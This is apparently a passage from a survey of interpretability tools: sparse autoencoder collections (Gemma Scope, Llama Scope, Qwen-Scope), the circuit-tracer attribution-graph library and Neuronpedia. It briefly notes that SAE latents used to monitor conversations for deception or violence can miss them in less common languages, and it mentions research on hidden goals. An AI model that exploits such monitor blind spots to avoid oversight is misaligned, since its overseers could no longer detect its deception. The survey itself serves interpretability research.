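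The closest case involves natural language autoencoders, which are models that describe activations in ordinary text. Lin and Chanin report that Chanin trained SAEs for experiments with early versions of these models. The team used the models to label SAE latents and to score existing labels. One scoring method almost always gave very bad scores, while two others worked tolerably. Francesco Zaffino later used one model's natural language autoencoder to describe SAE latents from a different model, after mapping one model's activations onto the other's. In these experiments, natural language autoencoders mostly helped people understand SAEs, and they don't need SAELens.

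Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs are in a similar position. Neuronpedia still hosts them, from a reformatted copy of the weights, and in November 2026 its *GPT2-Small* page listed them alongside individual neurons and ICA Lens, both new that month. People evidently still use GPT-2 small to try out ideas, so a researcher with a new method could compare it with SAEs from 2024 with very little effort, though the shared listing doesn't show that anyone has done so.

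## Gemma Scope: trained dictionaries tied to particular models

SAELens can load an SAE in one line of code, but someone has to train it first, and covering every layer of a modern language model takes far more hardware than most researchers have. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has done this twice, first with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models published on 31 July 2024. The team deprioritised basic research on SAEs eight months later, and nine months after that it published a successor several times larger.

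### The 2024 release

Google DeepMind (2024) hoped that outside researchers would apply techniques developed on small models to larger ones, where they could study problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks. Gemma Scope also came out while the Gemma 2 models were new. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced the 2-billion-parameter version the same day in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions had come out only in June.

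In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argue that a public collection was worth making because good SAEs for a large model are hard to train and take a lot of compute, while steering vectors and probes take little. Earlier work on modern models, some of them proprietary, had therefore usually covered only the residual stream at a single layer. Following a computation through a model requires SAEs at every layer.

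The team trained SAEs at three sites in each of the 2B model's 26 layers and the 9B model's 42 layers: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. For the 27B model, it trained SAEs only on the residual stream at three layers. The smallest SAEs have 16,384 latents and the largest have about a million. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The team also included transcoders for the 2B model and a few SAEs trained on the chat version of the 9B model.

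All of these are JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 gives 0 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.6. Earlier SAEs paid a penalty on the total activity of their latents, which gave training a reason to shrink even the latents that belonged there. Gemma Scope's training penalises the number of active latents instead:

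$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The last term counts the nonzero entries of $f(x)$, so the penalty for an active latent is the same however strongly it activates. A count doesn't change smoothly as a threshold moves, so the team had to approximate its gradient. Unlike a TopK SAE, a JumpReLU SAE can use more latents on some tokens than on others. Human raters found the latents of both types about equally interpretable.

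The team ran Gemma over billions of tokens, saved the activations to disk and trained many SAEs on the same files. For one layer of the 2B model's residual stream, 8 billion tokens at 2,304 numbers per token and four bytes per number come to about 74 terabytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Even so, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them. The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

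### The size of one dictionary

The smallest residual-stream SAE for Gemma 2 2B contains these parameters:

| Part | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Encoder matrix (16,384 × 2,304) | 37,748,736 |
| Decoder matrix (2,304 × 16,384) | 37,748,736 |
| Encoder bias, one per latent | 16,384 |
| Threshold, one per latent | 16,384 |
| Decoder bias, one per number in the activation | 2,304 |
| Total | 75,532,544 |

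The SAE's parameters take up about 300 megabytes at four bytes each. 26 such SAEs, one for each layer, have 1.96 billion parameters in total, about three quarters as many as the model. A single SAE with a million latents has about 4.8 billion, nearly twice as many as the model.

Training this small SAE took fairly little compute. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on 4 billion tokens took about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, plus the compute needed to run Gemma. A fifth of GPT-3's training compute is more than 30,000 times that. Many academic groups could have trained one of these SAEs, as Bloom did for GPT-2 small, but very few could have trained the whole collection.

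They might also have needed less data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and two other models. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token run closely matched latents from the 500-million-token run. Training on 50 million tokens raised the share to 29%.

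An SAE that a group trains itself with little compute can therefore perform well even though most of its latents differ from those in anyone else's. A public collection saves compute, and it also ensures that two groups who look up the same latent number in the same file are studying the same direction, although any faults in the file affect both groups.

### Why it doesn't fit Gemma 3

The encoder above multiplies a list of 2,304 numbers. Gemma 3's activations have 1,152 numbers in the 1B model, 2,560 in the 4B, 3,840 in the 12B and 5,376 in the 27B, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. None of these sizes matches 2,304, so the software stops with an error.

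Matching sizes wouldn't be enough either. Suppose someone rotated every vector in a model's residual stream with a matrix $Q$ and adjusted the model's weights to compensate. Once the learned scales of the normalisation steps are folded into the next matrices, the rotated model makes exactly the same predictions. But the input to latent $i$ changes:

$$w_i^{\top} h + b_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad w_i^{\top} Q h + b_i$$

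The latent now activates on the wrong text, unless somebody also replaces $w_i$ with $Qw_i$. Nothing forces two separately trained models to share an orientation, and they may not learn the same concepts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both use activations of 4,096 numbers, so an SAE for one would load into the other without an error but give meaningless results. Alibaba's collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has separate SAEs for each model.

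Some of the work of training a dictionary for one model can be reused for another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that models of different sizes learn similar representations, and that a fairly simple map, $h \mapsto Ah + c$, can translate one model's activations into another's. A dictionary direction $d$ then becomes $Ad$. Starting from a translated SAE reduced the compute needed to train one on the larger model by up to 50%. The new dictionary still needs training, however, and Google DeepMind's team started its base SAEs for Gemma 3 from random weights.

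### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma 3 came out in March 2025. The new dictionaries followed on 19 December, less than three weeks after the team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks.

Gemma 3 has five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of all ten models, including those at the 27B size, which the first release barely covered. Each layer has SAEs at the same three sites as in the first release, plus transcoders. Four layers per model have a wider range of sizes and sparsity levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and more than a trillion trained parameters.

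In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also changed the training, using the Matryoshka method to reduce absorption. They added a penalty to eliminate latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. For the chat models, they trained the base SAEs further on Gemma's own replies to users, which the first release lacked.

The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers. A model can spread one concept over neighbouring layers, and an SAE at a single layer then captures only part of it. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In a model with 26 layers, latents in the first layer need 26 output directions, those in the second need 25, and so on:

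$$26 + 25 + \dots + 1 = \frac{26 \times 27}{2} = 351$$

The team made cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. In a 26-layer model, the cross-layer decoder is 13.5 times as large as the decoders of 26 separate transcoders combined, given the same number of latents per layer. Every model size has crosscoders, a related design that covers four layers at a time.

The team was open about its lower expectations for SAE research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions the change in priorities and says the team hopes the dictionaries "will serve as a useful tool for the community". McDougall and colleagues say they released the collection because other researchers were increasingly using SAEs to study model behavior and trace circuits, and because work based on the first collection had been good. Google DeepMind's examples were studies of hallucination, secrets that a model knows, and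 ways to train safer models.

The open problems listed in the two technical papers reflect the change. The 2024 list by Lieberum and colleagues had a section on improving SAEs. McDougall and colleagues dropped that section, said they were less excited about new SAE designs, and added questions about unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals. The team no longer wanted to put much effort into better dictionaries but still expected people to learn from the existing ones.

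The team was probably less committed to SAEs in December 2025 than the release suggests. The technical paper is dated 16 September, although it cites work from October, so most of the training was probably finished before the December change of direction. Publishing finished weights takes little work compared with training them.

### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, and users often fine-tune it again. If each round made the dictionaries useless, a collection would go out of date almost immediately.

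*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this by replacing a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model worsened predictions only slightly more than one trained on the chat model. The result was similar for a small Qwen model. These comparisons excluded tokens with unusually large activations (fewer than 1% of tokens), on which the SAEs failed.

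Transfer also failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights. For Mistral, training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations repaired the problem tokens and made it about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

Lieberum and colleagues got a similar result with Gemma 2 9B, where base SAEs raised the chat model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. The base SAEs compared less well on reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing concepts, and that the few new ones have little effect on the next token. If so, a base SAE could miss the concepts specific to chat and still give a low loss, and those concepts may be the ones that matter for studying refusals or deception.

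*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. Tawfeek's finding that base SAEs failed completely on the chat version of Gemma 4 E4B supports this. The safest policy is to test each case, as two studies from 2026 did with the first Gemma Scope. One of them, *When Safety Speaks a Language*, applied base SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and confirmed that their reconstructions largely preserved the model's predictions.

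*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) investigates why AI agents built on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B make mistakes. Before looking at results, the researchers checked the SAE's fit and accepted a relative reconstruction error of 0.18. The fit was much worse on the prompt's final formatting token, where the error, measured on a different scale, was 0.87, compared with 0.34 on ordinary content. That estimate came from only five prompts, three of them identical, but it deserves attention because many researchers read activations at the end of the prompt.

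### Studying models with the dictionaries

The clearest example of research using Gemma Scope 2 as a ready-made tool is *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026). Chopra, an independent researcher, fine-tuned separate copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each, and the last used 50. Chopra then used the frozen SAEs to compare activations on the same test texts before and after training, at an early, a middle and a late layer.

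The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals. Similarity between the lists of latents fell much further, to 0.557 at the late layer after training on the sentence task. Chopra interprets this as a large change in meaning that does not show up in the raw activations.

Part of the contrast probably comes from the measure. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them relative to that length is

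$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

At $c = 0.96$ this is 0.28, so the activations had moved by more than a quarter of their length. JumpReLU thresholds can magnify this change, because a latent just above its threshold drops to zero if its input falls slightly.

Chopra then looked for the main directions in which activations had moved, and for latents that switched on or off along them. Some of these latents had little to do with the task. At the late layer, 40% of the switched latents for the sentence task, and 25% for mathematics, had labels about computer code. Training on refusals was also the only case with more switched latents in the early layer than in the late one, 30 compared with 10. Chopra concludes that safety training may work differently from other training. The evidence for that general claim is thin, because the analysis kept the ten latents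 that switched most often for each unusual direction, so the counts represent only three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

Chopra used nine SAEs on a 1B model, and the largest SAE had about 600 million parameters. Without the collection, a determined researcher could probably have trained similar SAEs, but would also have had to label the latents. Chopra got the labels from Neuronpedia.

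Other researchers used the 2024 collection to study models long after its successor came out. *When Safety Speaks a Language* studies how a model's handling of safety depends on the language of the conversation. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, an ordinary linear probe detected what the agent believed about its situation with an AUC of 0.99, but fifty latents reached only 0.80. However, ten latents were enough for the label describing the agent's behaviour. The belief result agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary probes usually beat SAEs when a researcher already has labels.

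### Studying the dictionaries themselves

Much of the other recent work tries to explain or improve SAEs themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested the automatic labels that most people rely on when they use Gemma Scope 2. A latent labeled "Olympic athletes" should activate on a sentence about an Olympic athlete in any language the model understands.

Serbian is well suited to this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one script to the other without changing the words. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both scripts, used an AI model to paraphrase them, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. Karne then ran each text through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents were active at the last token.

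The latents do seem to capture some meaning. Karne measured overlap as the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on either. It averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected latents that had activated on both texts in such a pair and had a label describing content. At layer 53 of 62, they failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence at these rates:

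| Version of the sentence | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian is an upper bound. It doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the difference between the last two rows is the stronger result. Labels from two AI models gave nearly the same ratio, so a better labeller probably wouldn't solve the problem. Karne suspects that latents work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data. A latent's failure to activate doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the meaning, since a more general latent may have activated instead.

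Someone using a latent to monitor conversations for violence or deception could miss them in a less common language, and the latent's label would not show this limitation. Lieberum and colleagues had found a related weakness in 2024, when their SAEs damaged the model's predictions most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset.

Karne needed SAEs at every layer of a 27B model. Even at the smallest size, these SAEs have about 11 billion parameters in total, and few people outside a large company could have trained them. But the study is partly an audit of Google's dictionaries, so it doesn't show that research on other subjects needed them.

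Three studies from October 2026 also use Gemma Scope dictionaries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* includes the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs in its experiments on Gemma 2 2B. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* audits Gemma Scope 2 latents on multiple-choice questions, separating those that predict a model's errors from those that affect its answers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* analyses SAEs for seven models. These SAEs include Gemma Scope 2 and Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs, the latter by then more than two and a half years old.

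Papers like these keep the download counts up, but the papers would lose most of their purpose if people stopped using SAEs. The stronger evidence that Gemma Scope carried over to other methods is that researchers adopted its transcoders for attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) still used the 2024 transcoders for its main results. The evidence for the SAEs is weaker, because people who use them to study fine-tuning, agents and languages still have to accept latents as a reasonable description of what a model represents.

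### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Two other collections cover models from Meta and Alibaba. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with Google's:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
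| Residual stream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention and MLP outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcoders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main training text | Google's own | Google's own | Public (SlimPajama) | Alibaba's own |

With Llama Scope, researchers could check whether a finding was specific to Gemma. Karne used it to repeat the measurements of overlap between languages and found the same general pattern.

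It is also easier to misuse. Before training an SAE, developers often divide activations by a constant $s$ to bring them to a standard size, and later users have to do the same. Lieberum and colleagues removed this step by multiplying the biases and thresholds by $s$ after training. If $z = W_e(x/s) + b_e$ is the original input to the latents, then

$$W_e x + s\,b_e = s z, \qquad \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{s\theta}(s z) = s\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z)$$

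The latents are $s$ times as large, and the decoder reconstructs $x$ at its original scale, so Gemma Scope users can pass in raw activations.

Llama Scope's files store the normalisation separately, along with the thresholds. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that SAELens 6.44.2 didn't apply them automatically, so the researchers had to apply them by hand. They warn that skipping a step produces degenerate latents.

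Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen-Scope in May 2026, more than a year after Google DeepMind deprioritised SAE research. It contains 544 TopK SAEs in 14 sets, each covering every layer of one of seven models. Three of the models have more than 25 billion parameters, and six of the seven are base models.

The Qwen team presents SAEs as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active latents by strength, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. The team also used latents to estimate how much benchmarks overlap, to classify toxic text, and to discourage mixed languages and endless repetition during training. The Chinese example is a single case, and a steering vector might have fixed the problem too. Still, Qwen-Scope is good evidence that a major company outside the original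 surge of SAE research found SAEs worth training.

Gaps in Qwen-Scope soon led researchers to train more SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from June 2026, introduces SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The researchers wanted chat models, public training text, and coverage of attention and MLP outputs, none of which Qwen-Scope offered for Qwen3. With these and Karvonen's SAEs, Qwen3-8B had dictionaries from at least three sources. Each dictionary numbers its latents separately, so a result about a latent in one can't simply be looked up in another.

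### How long a collection stays useful

The dates give several estimates, depending on what counts as useful:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From Gemma Scope (July 2024) to Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Under 8 months |
| From Gemma Scope to its replacement (December 2025) | Almost 17 months |
| From Gemma Scope to the latest studies using it (October 2026) | More than 2 years |
| From Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) to Gemma 4 (out by June 2026) | About 6 months at most |

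For a researcher who always wanted the newest Gemma model, the first collection was useful for less than eight months and the second for about six months at most. The second was useful for less time because it came out nine months after its models, while the first came out within about a month of its models.

For teaching, the 2024 dictionaries' useful life was closer to a year and a half. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that ARENA, the training programme whose interpretability exercises use TransformerLens, planned to replace them with the new ones. Switching was unusually easy for ARENA because Callum McDougall, who wrote those exercises, also led the work on Gemma Scope 2. Other teachers may have kept the older models for longer.

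Gemma Scope has lasted longest in research use. Gemma 2 remains available, so the dictionaries still match it exactly, and Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation directs people working with Gemma 2 to the original collection. The existing dictionaries and labels also give researchers a reason to keep choosing the same model. This makes results easier to compare, but it keeps some of the field working on a small model from 2024 that may lack the behaviours people now worry about. Google DeepMind cited Gemma 3's more complex behaviour as a reason for making new dictionaries.

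Keeping up with new models would mean repeating most of this training about once a year, and nobody has promised to. In mid-2026, researchers studying Gemma 4 had SAEs from Chanin and from the developer of gemma-loupe, but these covered far less of the model family than Google's collections did.

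## Circuit-tracer: transcoders put to a new use

In May 2025, Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B became part of circuit-tracer, a library for drawing attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library while in Anthropic's fellowship programme and released it two months after Anthropic published the method. How new this use of transcoders was depends on how attribution graphs use the transcoders' features.

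### From a prompt to a graph

The library first replaces each MLP with its transcoder. This alone gives a poor copy of the model, because errors in early layers feed into later ones. When Ameisen and colleagues put their largest cross-layer transcoder into an 18-layer research model, the copy predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for the best transcoder in its replication.

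To close the gap, the library adds back whatever each transcoder missed. At layer $\ell$, the error term is

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) - \mathrm{TC}^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

The copy now gives exactly the same output as the model, but only on this prompt, because the error terms would differ for any other text.

Next, the library freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. It also freezes the denominators in the normalisation steps. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains, this removes the remaining nonlinear steps between one transcoder and the next, so the effects of separate latents simply add up. For a latent $s$ and a later latent $t$, the direct effect is

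$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ covers every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, except routes through other latents, which appear in the graph as separate steps. Input tokens and error terms also have direct effects on $t$. The direct effects from all sources add up to the input of $t$, apart from any fixed bias.

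One backward pass from $t$, the operation that normally computes gradients in training, gives all of $t$'s incoming edges. Some earlier researchers instead switched off each active latent in turn and reran the model each time. By default, circuit-tracer starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability, and includes at most 7,500 latents.

The graph is still far too large to read, so the library prunes it. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges entering each node to sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

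$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a latent for Texas supplies 10% of the input to the output token "Austin" and half the input to a second latent, which supplies 60% of the input to "Austin". The influence of the Texas latent on "Austin" is then $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for 98% of the remaining influence. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, raising the first threshold from 80% to 95% increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236.

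### Replacing Texas with California

A pruned graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Hanna and colleagues tested one on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They read the texts that activated each latent and grouped the latents related to Texas by hand. They used a matching prompt about Oakland to form a group for California.

They then ran the Dallas prompt again and changed both groups in layers 16 to 21. They multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original value. These are the model's probabilities for the next token:

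| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The model's answer changed to the capital of the other state, which is good evidence that it represents the state as an intermediate step. The experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on that step without the intervention. Multiplying by −4 pushes latents well outside their normal range, and the graph for this prompt also has the direct path from Dallas to Austin mentioned earlier, which may be why Austin kept 8.7%.

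Ameisen and colleagues checked the method more broadly on their own models. They compared the influence between pairs of latents in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier latent in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later, so a graph is most reliable for short chains.

### Borrowed parts and new ones

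Anthropic confirmed in its announcement on 29 May 2025 that the library's Gemma graphs used the Gemma Scope transcoders. The Dallas probabilities above came from cross-layer transcoders that the fellows trained later, but another of their experiments used the Gemma Scope set. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma normally continued in Spanish. When the fellows reversed the latents for Spanish and doubled their strength, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

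Most other parts of the library also had a history:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Access to activations | TransformerLens |
| Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope |
| Transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B | Trained by the fellows |
| Method for building and pruning graphs | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Graph viewer | Anthropic's released front end |
| Hosting | Neuronpedia, through Decode Research |
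| Attribution code and memory management | New |

The new code was a substantial contribution. No public implementation of Anthropic's method existed when Hanna and Piotrowski began. Earlier open-source tools for circuits of latents had handled models of at most 2 billion parameters, while circuit-tracer handled models of up to 14 billion. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Users could also start from a single prompt, while earlier tools needed a dataset and a measure of success.

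This list strengthens the case for TransformerLens more than for Gemma Scope. Circuit-tracer's main class is a subclass of TransformerLens's HookedTransformer, so anyone tracing a circuit could also use TransformerLens's hooks. This is firmer evidence that TransformerLens was used in a later surge than its download count is.

Gemma Scope probably saved the fellows a modest amount of computing. The transcoders on Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* page have about 16,000 latents per layer. If each was trained on 4 billion tokens, training one for each of the 26 layers took about $4.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations take 210 hours on an H100 chip. At that rate, training the Gemma Scope set would take about 26 hours, plus the time to run Gemma and collect its activations. The fellows trained the Llama transcoders in the same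 release, so they could have made a set for Gemma too. Reusing Google's gave them tested weights from the start, but the project didn't depend on them.

### New transcoders and continued upkeep

By August 2025 circuit-tracer supported cross-layer transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues released several trained sets. Cross-layer transcoders give better graphs for the same number of parameters but need more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours for one set on Gemma 2 2B. A larger set for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

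Version 0.3.1 followed in January 2026. Chanin and colleagues report that it could access activations through NNsight instead of TransformerLens. Users could then trace any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if they had transcoders for it and wrote a short mapping. The release also added dozens of tests and support for Gemma 3 graphs. The README by Hanna and colleagues for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its example for the largest model loads a file from Gemma Scope 2, so circuit-tracer can use Google's second collection as well as its first.

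In April 2026 Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for TopK transcoders that Zhao's group at Meta had trained, according to Lin and colleagues. Hanna was still maintaining the library almost a year after its release, with help from people at other organisations. The official repository had by then moved to Decode Research, so its hosting no longer depended on a temporary fellowship.

Someone will have to adapt circuit-tracer before HookedTransformer disappears, because TransformerLens is still the default backend. The README describes the NNsight alternative as slower, less memory-efficient and experimental. A developer called Caerii published the 0.5.0 package from a separate copy of the repository, so the version number is a poor guide to how well the official repository is maintained.

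### Adding attention

Freezing attention makes the calculation possible but leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

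The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University addressed this by replacing the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces a layer's original heads with thousands of small ones. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction, as a latent does. The paper reports that Lorsa's heads score about as well as SAE latents on automated tests of interpretability.

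Lorsa heads can appear as nodes in a graph, which leaves the question of why a head attends to a particular token. Its attention score depends on two activations, $x_i$ at the token doing the looking and $x_j$ at the token it looks at. Writing both as sums of dictionary directions, and ignoring errors, normalisation and the encoding of position, gives

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_b$$

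Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one from each token. If each token has 100 active latents, there are 10,000 pairs, so a viewer has to select the strongest. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows the top pairs for each Lorsa head on Qwen3-1.7B and lets users generate these fuller graphs. OpenMOSS has its own code and weights for Lorsa, so this extends the method more than the library.

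*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model itself to use less attention. The researchers compared a sparse version of GPT-2 with the ordinary one on ten pruned attribution graphs, covering tasks such as choosing the right name and completing a range of years. Explaining 90% of the attention's contribution to the edges between latents took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Using the graphs to test another idea is close to what carrying over requires. But circuit-tracer's README lists no ready-made transcoders for GPT-2, so the result is better evidence that attribution graphs carried over than that circuit-tracer did.

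### Uses beyond language-model circuits

Clear cases of outsiders running the library are harder to find than mentions of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the name Circuit Tracer for Anthropic's original method, so counting mentions would mix the library with the method. One outside user is Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning. He built a tool that uses a technique from systems biology to search attribution graphs for small recurring patterns of connections. The tool accepts any graph in Neuronpedia's format.

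*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) cites circuit-tracer and extends attribution to concepts for a different research agenda, the study of how linear probes come to work. Lindsey and colleagues had listed graphs for probes as an open question a year earlier. The extension takes little new mathematics. A probe with weights $w$ reads a direction in the activations just as a latent does, so $w$ can replace $e_t$ in the formula for a direct effect. The latest version of circuit-tracer accepts such directions as targets.

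*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the construction to image generators. Each graph explains one latent, such as one for cat eyes, at a single position and a single denoising step, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

### The same dictionary, with the same errors

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to analyse circuits in 2024, before Anthropic's method existed. They studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years, the same behaviour that Goodfire chose for its replication. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as in that earlier work. They added error nodes, cross-layer transcoders, more global pruning and a much better viewer. Gemma Scope's transcoders were therefore used for what transcoders were designed to do, and calling this a "new use" is too generous.

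The graphs also inherited the weaknesses of sparse dictionaries. Whatever a transcoder misses enters the graph as an error node, which has no explanation and no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues traced a disguised request for malware and found that almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. Lindsey and colleagues report that such nodes often prevent them from following the important circuits.

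The replacement score, which measures this problem, is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels only through non-error nodes. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, the type circuit-tracer took from Gemma Scope. Researchers were still working on better dictionaries in November 2026, when *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported a gain of 0.04 over TopK transcoders that choose their active latents separately at each layer.

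Other faults don't show up in the score. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no single latent was active on all of them. Evidence also suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues point out that attribution graphs split this computation into separate latents for particular combinations of digits.

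The research question did change. SAE researchers mostly asked which concepts an activation contained, while an attribution graph shows how a model got from a prompt to an answer. A graph can be useful even with many latents missing, as long as the main path is visible and holds up under intervention. This difference is enough to treat attribution graphs as a later agenda, though one closely related to SAEs. By this standard, Gemma Scope's transcoders carried over, but only to a neighbouring method that shares most of their assumptions.

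Future graphs may not need trained dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found that both types of transcoder clearly outperformed ordinary neurons, but they expected neurons to give useful graphs as well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder latents are effectively neurons. Its method keeps only a layer's most active neurons and corrects the result with a learned linear map, which is far simpler than a dictionary. If this works as well on larger models, people could keep using the code for tracing and viewing graphs without training transcoders for every new model.

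## Neuronpedia: a public site that changed methods several times

The website Neuronpedia runs the circuit-tracer library, so people can draw a graph without installing anything. Johnny Lin created the site in summer 2023 as a reference for single neurons in GPT-2 small. Its main subject has since changed to SAEs, then to attribution graphs, and then to a series of methods published in 2026.

### A game about neurons

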